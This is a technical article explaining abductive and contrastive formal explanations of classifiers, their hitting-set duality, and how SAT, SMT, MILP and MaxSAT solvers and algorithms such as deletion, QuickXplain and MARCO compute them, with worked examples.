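# Abductive and contrastive formal explanations of classifiers, and how MaxSAT and SMT solvers compute them

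## The two kinds of explanation and the solvers that find them

A classifier is a function that assigns one class to every possible input, such as approval or refusal to a loan application. It may be a short list of rules, hundreds of decision trees or a neural network. Formal explainability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that uses logical proof to explain a classifier's individual decisions, and it works with two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the class, which answers "Why this class?" A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features whose values can be altered to change the class, which answers "Why not another class?"

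Better-known tools such as LIME, SHAP and Anchor sample a classifier's behaviour and estimate which features matter. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that their output can be logically unsound. For example, the same explanation may fit both an approved loan and a declined one. An abductive explanation (AXp) cannot fail in this way, because it holds for every input that shares the listed values. But an AXp describes only the classifier, so if a bank's classifier refuses people who would have repaid, those refusals still have AXps.

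### Definitions

The notation follows *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026). A classifier has m input variables, called features and numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, such as yes or no for "passed the exam" or a range of numbers for "age". An input x consists of one value xᵢ from each domain, and the function κ maps x to exactly one class, κ(x). Every class has at least one input. An instance (v, c) is a particular input v paired with its class c = κ(v), and each explanation concerns one instance.

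Take a set X of features. It is a weak AXp if every input that agrees with v on X has class c:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An AXp is a weak AXp from which no feature can drop out without breaking the guarantee.

Now take a set Y of features and free them, while every feature outside Y keeps its value from v. Y is a weak CXp if at least one input of another class comes within reach:

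there exists x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Any such x is a witness for Y. A CXp is a weak CXp that stops being one if any feature is removed. It guarantees less than an AXp, since one witness is enough. If age is a CXp for a refused loan, some other age gets the loan approved, though most other ages may well not.

The full set of features is always both a weak AXp and a weak CXp. It is a weak AXp because fixing every feature leaves only v, whose class is c. It is a weak CXp because freeing every feature allows any input, and some input has a different class as long as the classifier has at least two classes. Removing features until no more can be removed while the set remains a weak AXp gives an AXp, and doing the same for a weak CXp gives a CXp, so every instance has at least one of each.

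### A function with eight inputs

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva illustrate the definitions with three yes/no features and a classifier that gives class 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true, and class 0 otherwise. The instance is v = (1, 0, 0), which has class 0. There are eight possible inputs, so a table can show the whole function. The last column lists the features on which each input differs from v.

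| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Class | Differs from v on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 |

Fixing features 2 and 3 at x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 leaves two rows, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both have class 0, so {2, 3} is a weak AXp. Freeing feature 2 readmits (1, 1, 0), and freeing feature 3 readmits (1, 0, 1). Both of these rows have class 1, so neither feature can be dropped and {2, 3} is an AXp. It is the only AXp, because {1, 2} admits (1, 0, 1), {1, 3} admits (1, 1, 0), and every smaller set admits at least one of these two rows. The full set {1, 2, 3} is a weak AXp but not an AXp, because feature 1 can be dropped.

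Freeing feature 2 alone allows the input (1, 1, 0), which has class 1, so {2} is a CXp with that input as its witness. Likewise, {3} is a CXp with witness (1, 0, 1). Freeing feature 1 alone adds only (0, 0, 0), which still has class 0, so {1} is not a CXp. The AXp {2, 3} shares a feature with every CXp, and removing either of its features would break this. The next section proves that, for every classifier, each AXp is related to the CXps in this way, and each CXp to the AXps.

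Feature 1 appears in no explanation of either kind for this instance, although x₁ occurs in the formula. It does appear in an explanation for the input (0, 0, 0), which also has class 0. There, fixing x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0 guarantees the class whatever the value of x₂, so {1, 3} is an AXp, as is {2, 3}.

### Supersets, and why minimal does not mean smallest

Adding features to a weak AXp or a weak CXp gives another of the same kind, and every algorithm in this field relies on this fact. Suppose X is a weak AXp and X′ contains it. Inputs that agree with v on X′ also agree with v on X, so they have class c. Now suppose Y is a weak CXp and Y′ contains it. The witness for Y differs from v only on features in Y, all of which are in Y′, so it is also a witness for Y′.

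By definition, X is an AXp only if no proper subset of X is a weak AXp, and a set of 20 features has 1,048,575 proper subsets. However, only the 20 subsets that leave out a single feature need to be checked. Every other proper subset is contained in one of these, and any superset of a weak AXp is also a weak AXp, so if none of the 20 is a weak AXp, no smaller subset is either. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, points out that the algorithms for computing one AXp rely on this reduction from exponentially many checks to a linear number.

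A set that passes is subset-minimal, meaning that every feature in it is needed, but it may not be the smallest explanation, the one with the fewest features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) illustrates the difference with a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes/no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). It is a naive Bayes classifier, which means that it treats the features as independent within each class, and it admits anyone whose computed probability of admission is at least 0.5. Each "yes" raises the probability, so testing a set of "yes" values only requires setting all the other features to "no".

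An applicant with "yes" for all four features has exactly three AXps, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. W and G alone still give a probability of 0.91, and neither suffices by itself, so {W, G} is an AXp. W, F and E without good grades (G) give 0.56, which is also enough. Removing one more feature lowers the probability to 0.26, 0.12 or 0.01, depending on which pair stays, so {W, F, E} is an AXp too, even though it has one more feature than {W, G}.

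How much this matters in practice depends on the classifier. Shih and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats by 16 votes in the US House of Representatives. One congressman's classification as a Republican had 30 AXps, and the two smallest contained nine votes each. Across all the classifier's possible decisions, they counted 506 AXps, of which 35 had nine votes, 308 had ten and the longest had 13. For this classifier, a subset-minimal explanation is seldom more than a vote or two longer than the minimum.

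Finding a smallest AXp takes far more computation than finding a subset-minimal one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) measures the difference in solver calls. For a subset-minimal AXp, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of features, because a program can try to drop each feature once. A smallest AXp can take exponentially many calls. Finding one is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that complexity theorists presume to be harder than anything a SAT solver can settle in one call. Most of the work in later sections therefore aims at subset-minimal explanations and treats the smallest as an extra.

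### Asking for a counterexample

The definition of a weak AXp opens with "for all x". With 50 yes/no features that covers more than a quadrillion inputs, and nobody can print the table. The way round is to look for an exception. All inputs that agree with v on X have class c exactly when the following search comes up empty:

find x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A solver can answer this question. A program translates the classifier into constraints, adds equations that fix the features in X to their given values, adds a constraint that the class be different, and passes everything to the solver. If the solver proves that no x satisfies the constraints, X is a weak AXp; if it finds such an x, X is not. Each such call is an entailment check, since it decides whether the values of the features in X entail the class.

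When the check fails, the solver returns an x that agrees with v on X but has another class, so the features outside X form a weak CXp. In general, X is a weak AXp exactly when the remaining features do not form a weak CXp, so one call decides both. In the eight-row example, suppose the program fixes only x₃ = 0 and requires class 1. The solver must return (1, 1, 0), the only such input, so {3} is not a weak AXp and {1, 2} is a weak CXp. Because (1, 1, 0) differs from v only on feature 2, {2} is also a weak CXp.

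The method requires only that the solver's language can express the classifier and that adding constraints to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. The second condition holds for all the solvers below. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) present this as the attraction of their approach, because the same procedure explains any model that someone can encode.

The term "abductive" comes from logic, where abduction is the search for hypotheses that, together with a background theory, entail an observation without contradicting the theory. Here the encoded classifier is the theory, the feature values of the input v are the available hypotheses, and the class is the observation. The hypotheses cannot contradict the theory because v satisfies both.

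### SAT, SMT, MILP and MaxSAT

A SAT solver decides whether a formula of true/false variables can come out true. Most such solvers expect the formula as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables by "or", and all of the clauses must hold together. For the running example, the demand for class 1 becomes two clauses:

(x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃).

If x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 are added, the clause on the right can't be satisfied. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which confirms that {2, 3} is a weak AXp without checking the table. If only x₃ = 0 is added, the clauses force x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the counterexample found above. Real classifiers also need auxiliary variables, such as one that is true exactly when a given rule applies. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but according to Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, modern solvers routinely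 decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") extends a SAT solver with theories such as linear arithmetic over real numbers. It can take a formula like this one, where p and q are real:

p + q > 3, and p ≤ 2, and q ≤ 2, and (p < 1 or q < 1).

The logical part of the solver has to make one side of the "or" true. If it chooses p < 1, the arithmetic part derives that q must exceed 2, which violates the bound on q. If it chooses q < 1, then p must exceed 2, which violates the bound on p. Both choices fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Classifiers that add up numerical scores and compare the totals are easy to write as formulas of this kind.

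A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to integers. In an example from the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, a classifier takes two integers, i₁ and i₂, so its truth table would have infinitely many rows. It gives class 2 if both integers are at most 0, and class 1 otherwise. The encoding uses two 0/1 variables, where z₁ = 1 exactly when i₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ = 1 exactly when i₂ ≤ 0, so class 2 requires z₁ + z₂ = 2. The instance is (3, 2), with class 1. To check whether {1} is a weak AXp, the solver fixes i₁ = 3 and maximises z₁ + z₂. Since z₁ must be 0, the maximum is 1, and class 2 is impossible for any i₂. So {1} is an AXp, and by the same reasoning so is {2}. The only CXp is {1, 2}, with (0, 0) as one witness.

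A MaxSAT solver works with two sorts of clause. It must satisfy all the hard ones, and among the ways of doing so it picks one that satisfies the greatest total weight of soft ones. Marques-Silva's survey has a convenient miniature, here with the variables renamed:

- hard: (not a or not b), (not a or not c)
- soft, with weight 1 each: a, b, c

The three soft clauses cannot all hold. The best choice gives up a and keeps b and c, for a total weight of 2.

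The same example illustrates some terms used in later sections. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of constraints that contradict one another. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard clauses, but would not if any one of its clauses were removed. The MUSes here are {a, b} and {a, c}. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set of soft clauses whose removal restores consistency, when removing only some of them would not. The MCSes here are {a} and {b, c}. The solver gives up {a}, the MCS of least weight.

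Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, applied these terms to explanations. Their encoding makes the constraint "the class is not c" hard and each equation xᵢ = vᵢ soft. Together these constraints are contradictory, since v has class c. Each MUS is then an AXp, because its equations suffice to rule out every other class. Each MCS is a CXp, because dropping its equations allows another class. In the running example the hard clauses are (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃), and the soft ones are x₁, not x₂ and not x₃. A MaxSAT solver can satisfy two of the three soft clauses by dropping either "not x₂" or "not x₃", which correspond to the CXps {2} and {3}. A single MaxSAT call therefore finds a smallest CXp, while finding a smallest AXp requires a longer procedure that alternates between two kinds of call.

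### Compiling the classifier instead

According to Marques-Silva, the field grew out of the independent work of two teams, only one of which used solvers. The other team, Shih, Choi and Darwiche at the University of California, Los Angeles, translated the whole classifier once into a structure that makes questions about it easy to answer. They worked with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from a network of conditional probabilities, and translated them into ordered decision diagrams. To classify an input with such a diagram, one starts at the top node, tests the feature named there, follows the branch for its value and repeats until a leaf gives "yes" or "no". Their compiler builds the diagram one feature at a time and merges any two nodes whose remaining sub-classifiers give the same output for every input. The diagram for the 16 votes has 630 nodes,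 compared with 65,536 possible inputs.

The program then finds AXps by traversing the diagram from the top down. At each feature, it can drop the feature if the explanation works on both branches, or keep it at the instance's value. Compilation is the slow step. Shih and colleagues proved it NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, and for n yes/no features the bound on the diagram's size grows as 2^(n/2).

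Ignatiev and colleagues made this complaint in 2018, and added that the method was specific to Bayesian networks. Marques-Silva, a co-author of that paper, wrote in 2022 that the exponential worst case is common in practice. For Bayesian networks, this criticism now looks too harsh. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) ran a new compiler on 554 problems with a limit of four hours each. It finished 492, compared with 166 for the earlier general method. On one problem with 22 yes/no features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the resulting circuit had 2,453 nodes for a function with 4,194,304 possible inputs. The test problems had only 13 to 30 features, so the results don't show how the compiler performs with hundreds. Unlike solver calls, compilation does the slow work once per classifier, and later questions take little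 computation.

One of those questions is how to express all the AXps of a decision in a single formula. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) named this formula the complete reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. In their version of the admissions example, the classifier admits anyone who passed the exam and meets at least one of three further conditions: an earlier application, good grades or work experience. An applicant called Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but lacks good grades. His admission has two AXps, exam plus earlier application and exam plus work experience. The complete reason joins them: he passed the exam, and he had applied before or had work experience. A program can compute the complete reason from a suitable circuit in time linear in the circuit's size, but listing the separate AXps takes further work.

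### Other names for the same things

The two schools use different names for an AXp. Shih and colleagues called it a PI-explanation, after "prime implicant", the term in logic for a conjunction that guarantees a formula but would no longer do so if any part were removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called it an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth called it a sufficient reason, and Darwiche's later survey, *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), credits their paper with the first use of that term. For yes/no classifiers, all three names refer to the same sets.

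The terminology for contrastive explanations is more confusing. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) took the term "contrastive explanation" from the computer scientist Tim Miller and gave it the formal definition above. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the corresponding notion a necessary reason. But in 2020 Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" for a sufficient reason that is the only one. In the eight-row example, the older usage gives one necessary reason, the set {2, 3}, and the newer usage gives two, {2} and {3}. When there are three or more classes, Zhang and Darwiche reserve "contrastive" for a change to one named class, such as from disease type 2 to type 0, whereas a CXp as defined here accepts a change to any other class.

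## Why each kind determines the other: a three-rule decision list

A decision list is a classifier made of ordered rules, in which the first rule whose condition holds decides the class. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use a list of three rules to illustrate how AXps and CXps are related. It has five features, each with the values 0, 1 and 2, and two classes, plus and minus:

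- If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then minus.
- Else if x₃ ≠ 1, then plus.
- Else minus.

The instance is v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has class minus. Only the middle rule gives plus, and an input gets that far only if the top rule does not apply. So the class is plus exactly when

x₃ ≠ 1, and (x₁ ≠ 1 or x₂ ≠ 1).

To guarantee minus, the fixed features must make this condition impossible. Fixing x₃ = 1 alone is enough, and so is fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together. Any set that contains neither {3} nor {1, 2} leaves x₃ free along with x₁ or x₂, and setting those free features to 0 gives plus. The AXps are therefore {3} and {1, 2}.

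The prediction can become plus only if the freed features include 3 and at least one of 1 and 2. The CXps are therefore {1, 3}, with witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), and {2, 3}, with witness (1, 2, 2, 1, 1). Features 4 and 5 appear in no explanation because no rule uses them.

{3} is an AXp even though x₃ does not appear in the rule that classifies v. When x₃ = 1, an input that does not match the top rule also does not match the middle one, so the last rule applies, and it gives minus too. Using the applicable rule as the explanation would miss this AXp. The rule can also be longer than necessary. In an eight-rule list from the same paper, the rule that classifies the input (1, 0, 1, 1) has four conditions, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 already guarantee the class.

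This derivation was easy because the condition for plus fits on one line. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one AXp of a decision list is NP-hard in general. As part of the proof, they turn any SAT problem into a decision list. For each clause, they write a rule that gives minus when the clause is false, and they end the list with a default of plus. An input then has class plus exactly when it makes every clause true, so finding such an input solves the SAT problem.

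### Hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element breaks this property.

The two CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 alone hits both. A hitting set without feature 3 needs feature 1 to hit {1, 3} and feature 2 to hit {2, 3}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {3} and {1, 2}, which are the AXps. In the other direction, a set that hits both AXps needs feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which are the CXps. Anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can compute all those of the other kind without querying the classifier again.

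Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) proved that, for every classifier and every instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa.

### The proof

Let F be the set of all features, and F \ X the features outside X. As the previous section explained, X is a weak AXp exactly when F \ X is not a weak CXp, because an input of another class that agrees with v on X shows both that X is not a weak AXp and that F \ X is a weak CXp. In the decision list, 20 of the 32 sets of features are weak AXps, and the complements of the other 12 are the weak CXps.

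The previous section also implies that a set is a weak CXp exactly when it contains a CXp, and a weak AXp exactly when it contains an AXp.

These facts give a chain of equivalent statements:

- X is a weak AXp.
- F \ X is not a weak CXp.
- F \ X contains no CXp.
- X shares a feature with every CXp.

The last two are equivalent because a CXp lies inside F \ X exactly when it has no feature in X. So the weak AXps are exactly the hitting sets of the CXps. Since the AXps are the minimal weak AXps, they are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, which proves half of the theorem.

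For the other half, exchange the roles. Y is a weak CXp exactly when F \ Y is not a weak AXp, which means that F \ Y contains no AXp, or in other words that Y shares a feature with every AXp. The minimal sets of this kind are the CXps. ∎

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how many values a feature has, so the theorem covers neural networks with real-valued inputs as well as short lists of rules. The theorem also holds when only inputs within a set distance of v are considered. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves a version for inputs with some values unspecified, and *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends the result to explanations that give ranges of values.

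The theorem is also useful for checking explanations worked out by hand. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. The user skips anything long, reads anything short that starts a new thread, and reads a short follow-up only if the author is known. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only AXp. This can't be right, because {thread} would then be a CXp, and changing "new" to "follow-up" leaves the prediction at "reads" when the author is known. The CXps are {length} and {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets are the AXps {length, thread} and {length, author}. The tree predicts "reads" whenever {length, author} is fixed, because the user reads every short item by a known author.

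### Reiter's theorem on faulty circuits

The 2020 paper derives the theorem differently, using the MUSes and MCSes of the previous section. For the decision list, the hard constraint is the condition for plus, and the soft constraints are the five equations x₁ = 1 to x₅ = 1. The equation x₃ = 1 contradicts the hard constraint by itself, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 contradict it together, so these are the two MUSes. Restoring consistency requires dropping x₃ = 1 and either x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1, which gives the two MCSes. The MUSes correspond to the AXps and the MCSes to the CXps, and the paper then relies on a 1980s theorem about finding faults in machines.

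Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a description of how a system's components behave when they work, and an observation that could not occur if they all worked. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the observation is consistent with all the others working. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, and that it is enough to consider the minimal conflict sets.

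Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits. It has two exclusive-or gates (X₁ and X₂), two and-gates (A₁ and A₂) and an or-gate (O₁). Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but it outputs a sum bit of 1 and a carry bit of 0. The sum bit comes from X₁ and X₂, so at least one of them is faulty. If X₁, A₂ and O₁ all worked, the carry bit would be 1 for these inputs, so at least one of those three is faulty too. The minimal hitting sets of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁} are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}, the three diagnoses Reiter lists.

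Marques-Silva translates this to classifiers by treating each feature as a component that "works" when it keeps its value from v. The observation is that the class is not c. The minimal conflict sets are then the AXps, and the diagnoses are the CXps. Marques-Silva concedes that this translation can look somewhat artificial. Reiter's theorem also shows only that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps, so the other direction needs the symmetric argument given above. The translation is useful mainly because programs that list MUSes and MCSes need only minor changes to list explanations.

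### What follows for single features

If {i} is a CXp, every AXp must hit it, so every AXp contains feature i. Conversely, if every AXp contains i, then {i} hits them all and the empty set does not, so {i} is a CXp. In the decision list, the AXps {3} and {1, 2} share no feature, so changing a single feature cannot turn the prediction from minus to plus. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, since {3} is an AXp, every CXp contains feature 3, and the prediction cannot become plus unless x₃ changes.

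One entailment check per feature, with all the other features fixed, finds all the CXps of size one. This is useful when a complete list of explanations can't be computed. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier that sums the scores of 100 decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For a real 6, they found many pixels, some at the edge of the image, that could each change the class alone. The image generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had evidently learned to treat them as a sign of a fake. By the result above, every AXp for that 6 must contain all of the pixels they found.

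A feature is also in some AXp exactly when it is in some CXp. Suppose feature i is in an AXp X. Since X is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, removing i from X leaves some CXp unhit, and that CXp must contain i. The same argument works in the other direction.

This duality can make it easy to decide whether a feature is in any AXp. A decision tree may have a great many AXps for one instance, but it has at most one CXp for each leaf with another class, because reaching that leaf requires changing exactly the features whose values in v lead off its path. A program can therefore answer the question by going through the leaves. Later work used the duality to prove that this question takes only polynomial time for decision trees, as Ignatiev and colleagues noted in a 2021 summary.

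### Contrastive explanations aimed at one class

So far, "why not" has meant "why not any other class". People often have a particular class in mind, and with three or more classes the theorem then fails. Suppose a student takes two tests. Passing neither means "fail", passing one means "resit" and passing both means "pass". The student has passed neither:

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
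| not passed | not passed | fail |
| passed | not passed | resit |
| not passed | passed | resit |
| passed | passed | pass |

Changing either result alone leads to "resit", so the ordinary CXps are {1} and {2}, and the only AXp is {1, 2}. A CXp aimed at "pass" has to change both results, so the only one is {1, 2}. Its minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}, but neither is an AXp. If only the result of test 1 is fixed, the student could have passed test 2, and the class would then be "resit".

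The first step of the proof no longer holds, because even if no input within reach has class "pass", some may have class "resit" rather than "fail". The theorem does apply if we merge "fail" and "resit" into a single class, "not pass". The minimal sets that guarantee "not pass" are {1} and {2}, which are the minimal hitting sets of {1, 2}. So CXps aimed at one class do have a dual, but it explains why the student did not pass, which is a weaker claim than that the student failed.

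Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the restriction and show that finding an aimed CXp is still straightforward. A program starts with every feature free, so the desired class is reachable. It then fixes the features one by one at their values in v, freeing a feature again if fixing it makes the desired class unreachable. The features still free at the end form the explanation.

### Explanations that do not depend on an instance

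*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) established a separate duality a year earlier, between absolute explanations and counterexamples. An absolute explanation of a class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input that has them. The values are not taken from a particular instance v. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class. It is therefore stronger than a CXp, which only makes another class possible.

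In the decision list, the absolute explanations of minus are {x₃ = 1} and {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1}. A counterexample must set x₃ to 0 or 2 and also set x₁ or x₂ to 0 or 2, so there are eight counterexamples, such as {x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0}. The absolute explanations happen to match the AXps of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The instance (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) also has class minus, but its only AXp is {1, 2}.

The 2019 theorem replaces hitting with "breaking". Two sets of feature values break each other if they give different values to the same feature. Every absolute explanation of a class breaks every counterexample to it, because otherwise some input would match both and have two classes. The counterexamples are the minimal consistent sets of values that break every absolute explanation, and the absolute explanations are the minimal consistent sets that break every counterexample.

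The paper defines an adversarial example as the input of another class that is closest to a given instance. To find one, a program can take the counterexample closest to the instance and copy the values of the remaining features from the instance. For (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the counterexample {x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0} is among the closest, and it gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), the witness for the CXp {1, 3}.

Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the duality on small neural networks that tell handwritten 5s from 6s in black-and-white images. For one image of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. Any one of these pixels guaranteed class 5 if it was black, so there were 20 absolute explanations of one pixel each. A counterexample had to break all 20 explanations, so the only one turned the whole patch white, which changed the class to 6. For an image of a 6, the patch had seven pixels, and turning them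 all black changed the class to 5. The researchers chose the patches because they expected those pixels to decide the class, so such a neat pattern may be rare elsewhere.

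## Listing every explanation of a decision

Before a program can list all the explanations of a decision, it needs a way to find one. The usual method is deletion, which starts from the full set of features and tries to drop each in turn. Marques-Silva writes it as one procedure for both kinds of explanation:

```
W ← all features
for each feature i:
    if W without i passes the test:
        W ← W without i
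return W
```

A set passes the AXp test if it is a weak AXp, and the CXp test if it is a weak CXp. Each test is one entailment check.

In the three-rule decision list, an input has class plus exactly when x₃ ≠ 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ differs from 1. The instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has class minus. Trying the features in numerical order gives these two runs:

| Try to drop | AXp run: fixed features | Can the class be plus? | CXp run: free features | Can the class be plus? |
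|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | no, drop 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | yes, drop 1 |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | no, drop 2 | {3, 4, 5} | no, keep 2 |
| 3 | {4, 5} | yes, keep 3 | {2, 4, 5} | no, keep 3 |
| 4 | {3, 5} | no, drop 4 | {2, 3, 5} | yes, drop 4 |
| 5 | {3} | no, drop 5 | {2, 3} | yes, drop 5 |

The results are the AXp {3} and the CXp {2, 3}, and each run takes five calls, one per feature.

One pass is enough because both tests are monotone, meaning that if a set passes, so does every set that contains it. In the AXp run, feature 3 stays because {4, 5} fails. Every later set without feature 3 is a subset of {4, 5} and would also fail, so the program never has to try removing feature 3 again.

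The order in which the program tries to drop features determines which AXp it finds. If it tries feature 3 first, {1, 2, 4, 5} passes the check, features 1 and 2 then have to stay, and the result is the AXp {1, 2}. The program can find any given AXp by trying the features outside it first, since it can drop all of them. A user who prefers an explanation without a certain feature can therefore have the program try to drop that feature first, which works if such an explanation exists.

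Solvers usually return more than a yes or no, and the extra information can reduce the number of calls. Suppose the first check of the CXp run returns the witness (1, 2, 2, 1, 1). It differs from the instance only on features 2 and 3, so the program can drop features 4 and 5 without checking them. Likewise, when a check finds no input of another class, many solvers return an unsatisfiable core, and the program can drop every feature whose equation is not in the core.

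### Finding one explanation in fewer calls

Plain deletion needs 1,024 calls for a classifier with 1,024 features, even if the AXp it finds contains only one feature. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can discard many features in a single call. Rodler (2020) proved the algorithm correct in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, after finding that even professors who specialise in algorithms needed considerable time to understand how it works.

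QuickXplain splits the features into two halves and tests whether the left half is enough to guarantee the decision. If it is, QuickXplain discards the right half. If it isn't, the right half must contain at least one necessary feature, so QuickXplain searches there with the left half fixed. It then searches the left half with only the necessary features from the right half fixed. Each search splits its own set in the same way.

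On the decision list, the program might split the features into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Fixing {1, 2} guarantees minus, so the program drops features 3, 4 and 5 after one call. Fixing only {1} or only {2} does not guarantee minus, so it keeps both features. It finds the AXp {1, 2} in three calls.

The number of calls this saves depends on the size of the explanation. If only one of 1,024 features is necessary, QuickXplain halves the set ten times, making one or two calls each time, for a total of 10 to 20. If all 1,024 are necessary, every split produces failed tests, and QuickXplain makes 2,046 calls, about twice as many as deletion.

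An alternative called progression tries to drop one feature, then two more, then four more, and keeps doubling until a test fails. A binary search within the last block then finds a feature that has to stay, and the doubling starts again. Like QuickXplain, progression saves time when most features are irrelevant. But neither method always saves time. When Ignatiev and Marques-Silva implemented QuickXplain for decision lists, simple deletion was faster.

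For a CXp, the number of calls can be much lower, even in the worst case. A program can add a limit k to the question it puts to the solver:

find x such that κ(x) ≠ c and x differs from v on at most k features.

Binary search then finds the smallest k for which such an input exists. The features that change in that input form a smallest CXp, because a smaller one would have allowed a smaller k. In the decision list, the smallest k is 2. For an image of 784 pixels, ten calls are enough. Each call is harder than an entailment check because its formula must also encode a count of the changed features, so making fewer calls may not save time. A MaxSAT solver can run this kind of search internally, so a single MaxSAT call also finds a smallest CXp.

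Ignatiev and colleagues contrast this logarithmic bound with AXps, for which every known algorithm needs a linear number of calls in the worst case. The bounds differ because a solver can search for the features of a small CXp and an input that changes the class at the same time. A small AXp requires a set of features such that every input that agrees with v on them has class c. One SAT call cannot in general settle a "there is" followed by a "for all", so the program has to choose a set itself and use the solver to check only that set.

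### Finding all of them

Repeating deletion with different orders is a poor way to list every explanation. The runs keep returning sets that the program already has, and nothing indicates when the list is complete. The standard method is an adaptation of MARCO, an algorithm that Mark Liffiton, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues developed for contradictory sets of constraints. It uses the duality between AXps and CXps to choose which set to test next:

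```
A ← empty list of AXps
C ← empty list of CXps
repeat:
    X ← a minimal hitting set of C that contains no AXp in A
    if there is no such X: stop
    if X is a weak AXp:
        report X and add it to A
    else:
        extract a CXp from the counterexample
        report it and add it to C
```

Here is a complete run on the decision list:

| Proposed set | Entailment check | What the program learns |
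|---|---|---|
| the empty set | fails, since (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) has class plus | CXp {1, 3} |
| {1} | fails, since (1, 2, 2, 1, 1) has class plus | CXp {2, 3} |
| {3} | passes | AXp {3} |
| {1, 2} | passes | AXp {1, 2} |
| no set left | | the list is complete |

At the start there are no CXps to hit, so the empty set is a valid proposal. Once the program has found the CXp {1, 3}, it must propose a set that contains 1 or 3, and here it picks {1}. After it finds {2, 3}, the minimal hitting sets are {3} and {1, 2}. Both are AXps, and the program blocks each one after reporting it, so no proposals remain.

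A counterexample may change more features than necessary, so the program runs deletion on the changed features to reduce them to a CXp. In the run above, each counterexample changes two features, and two further calls confirm that neither change is enough alone. The run takes eight entailment checks in total, for a classifier with 32 possible sets of features.

If the proposed set X passes, it is an AXp. X is a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far, so removing any feature leaves one of those CXps unhit, and the smaller set is then not a weak AXp. If X fails, the round produces a CXp that shares no feature with X. This CXp must be new, because X shares a feature with every CXp already on the list. Every round but the last therefore adds one explanation, so the number of rounds is the total number of explanations plus one.

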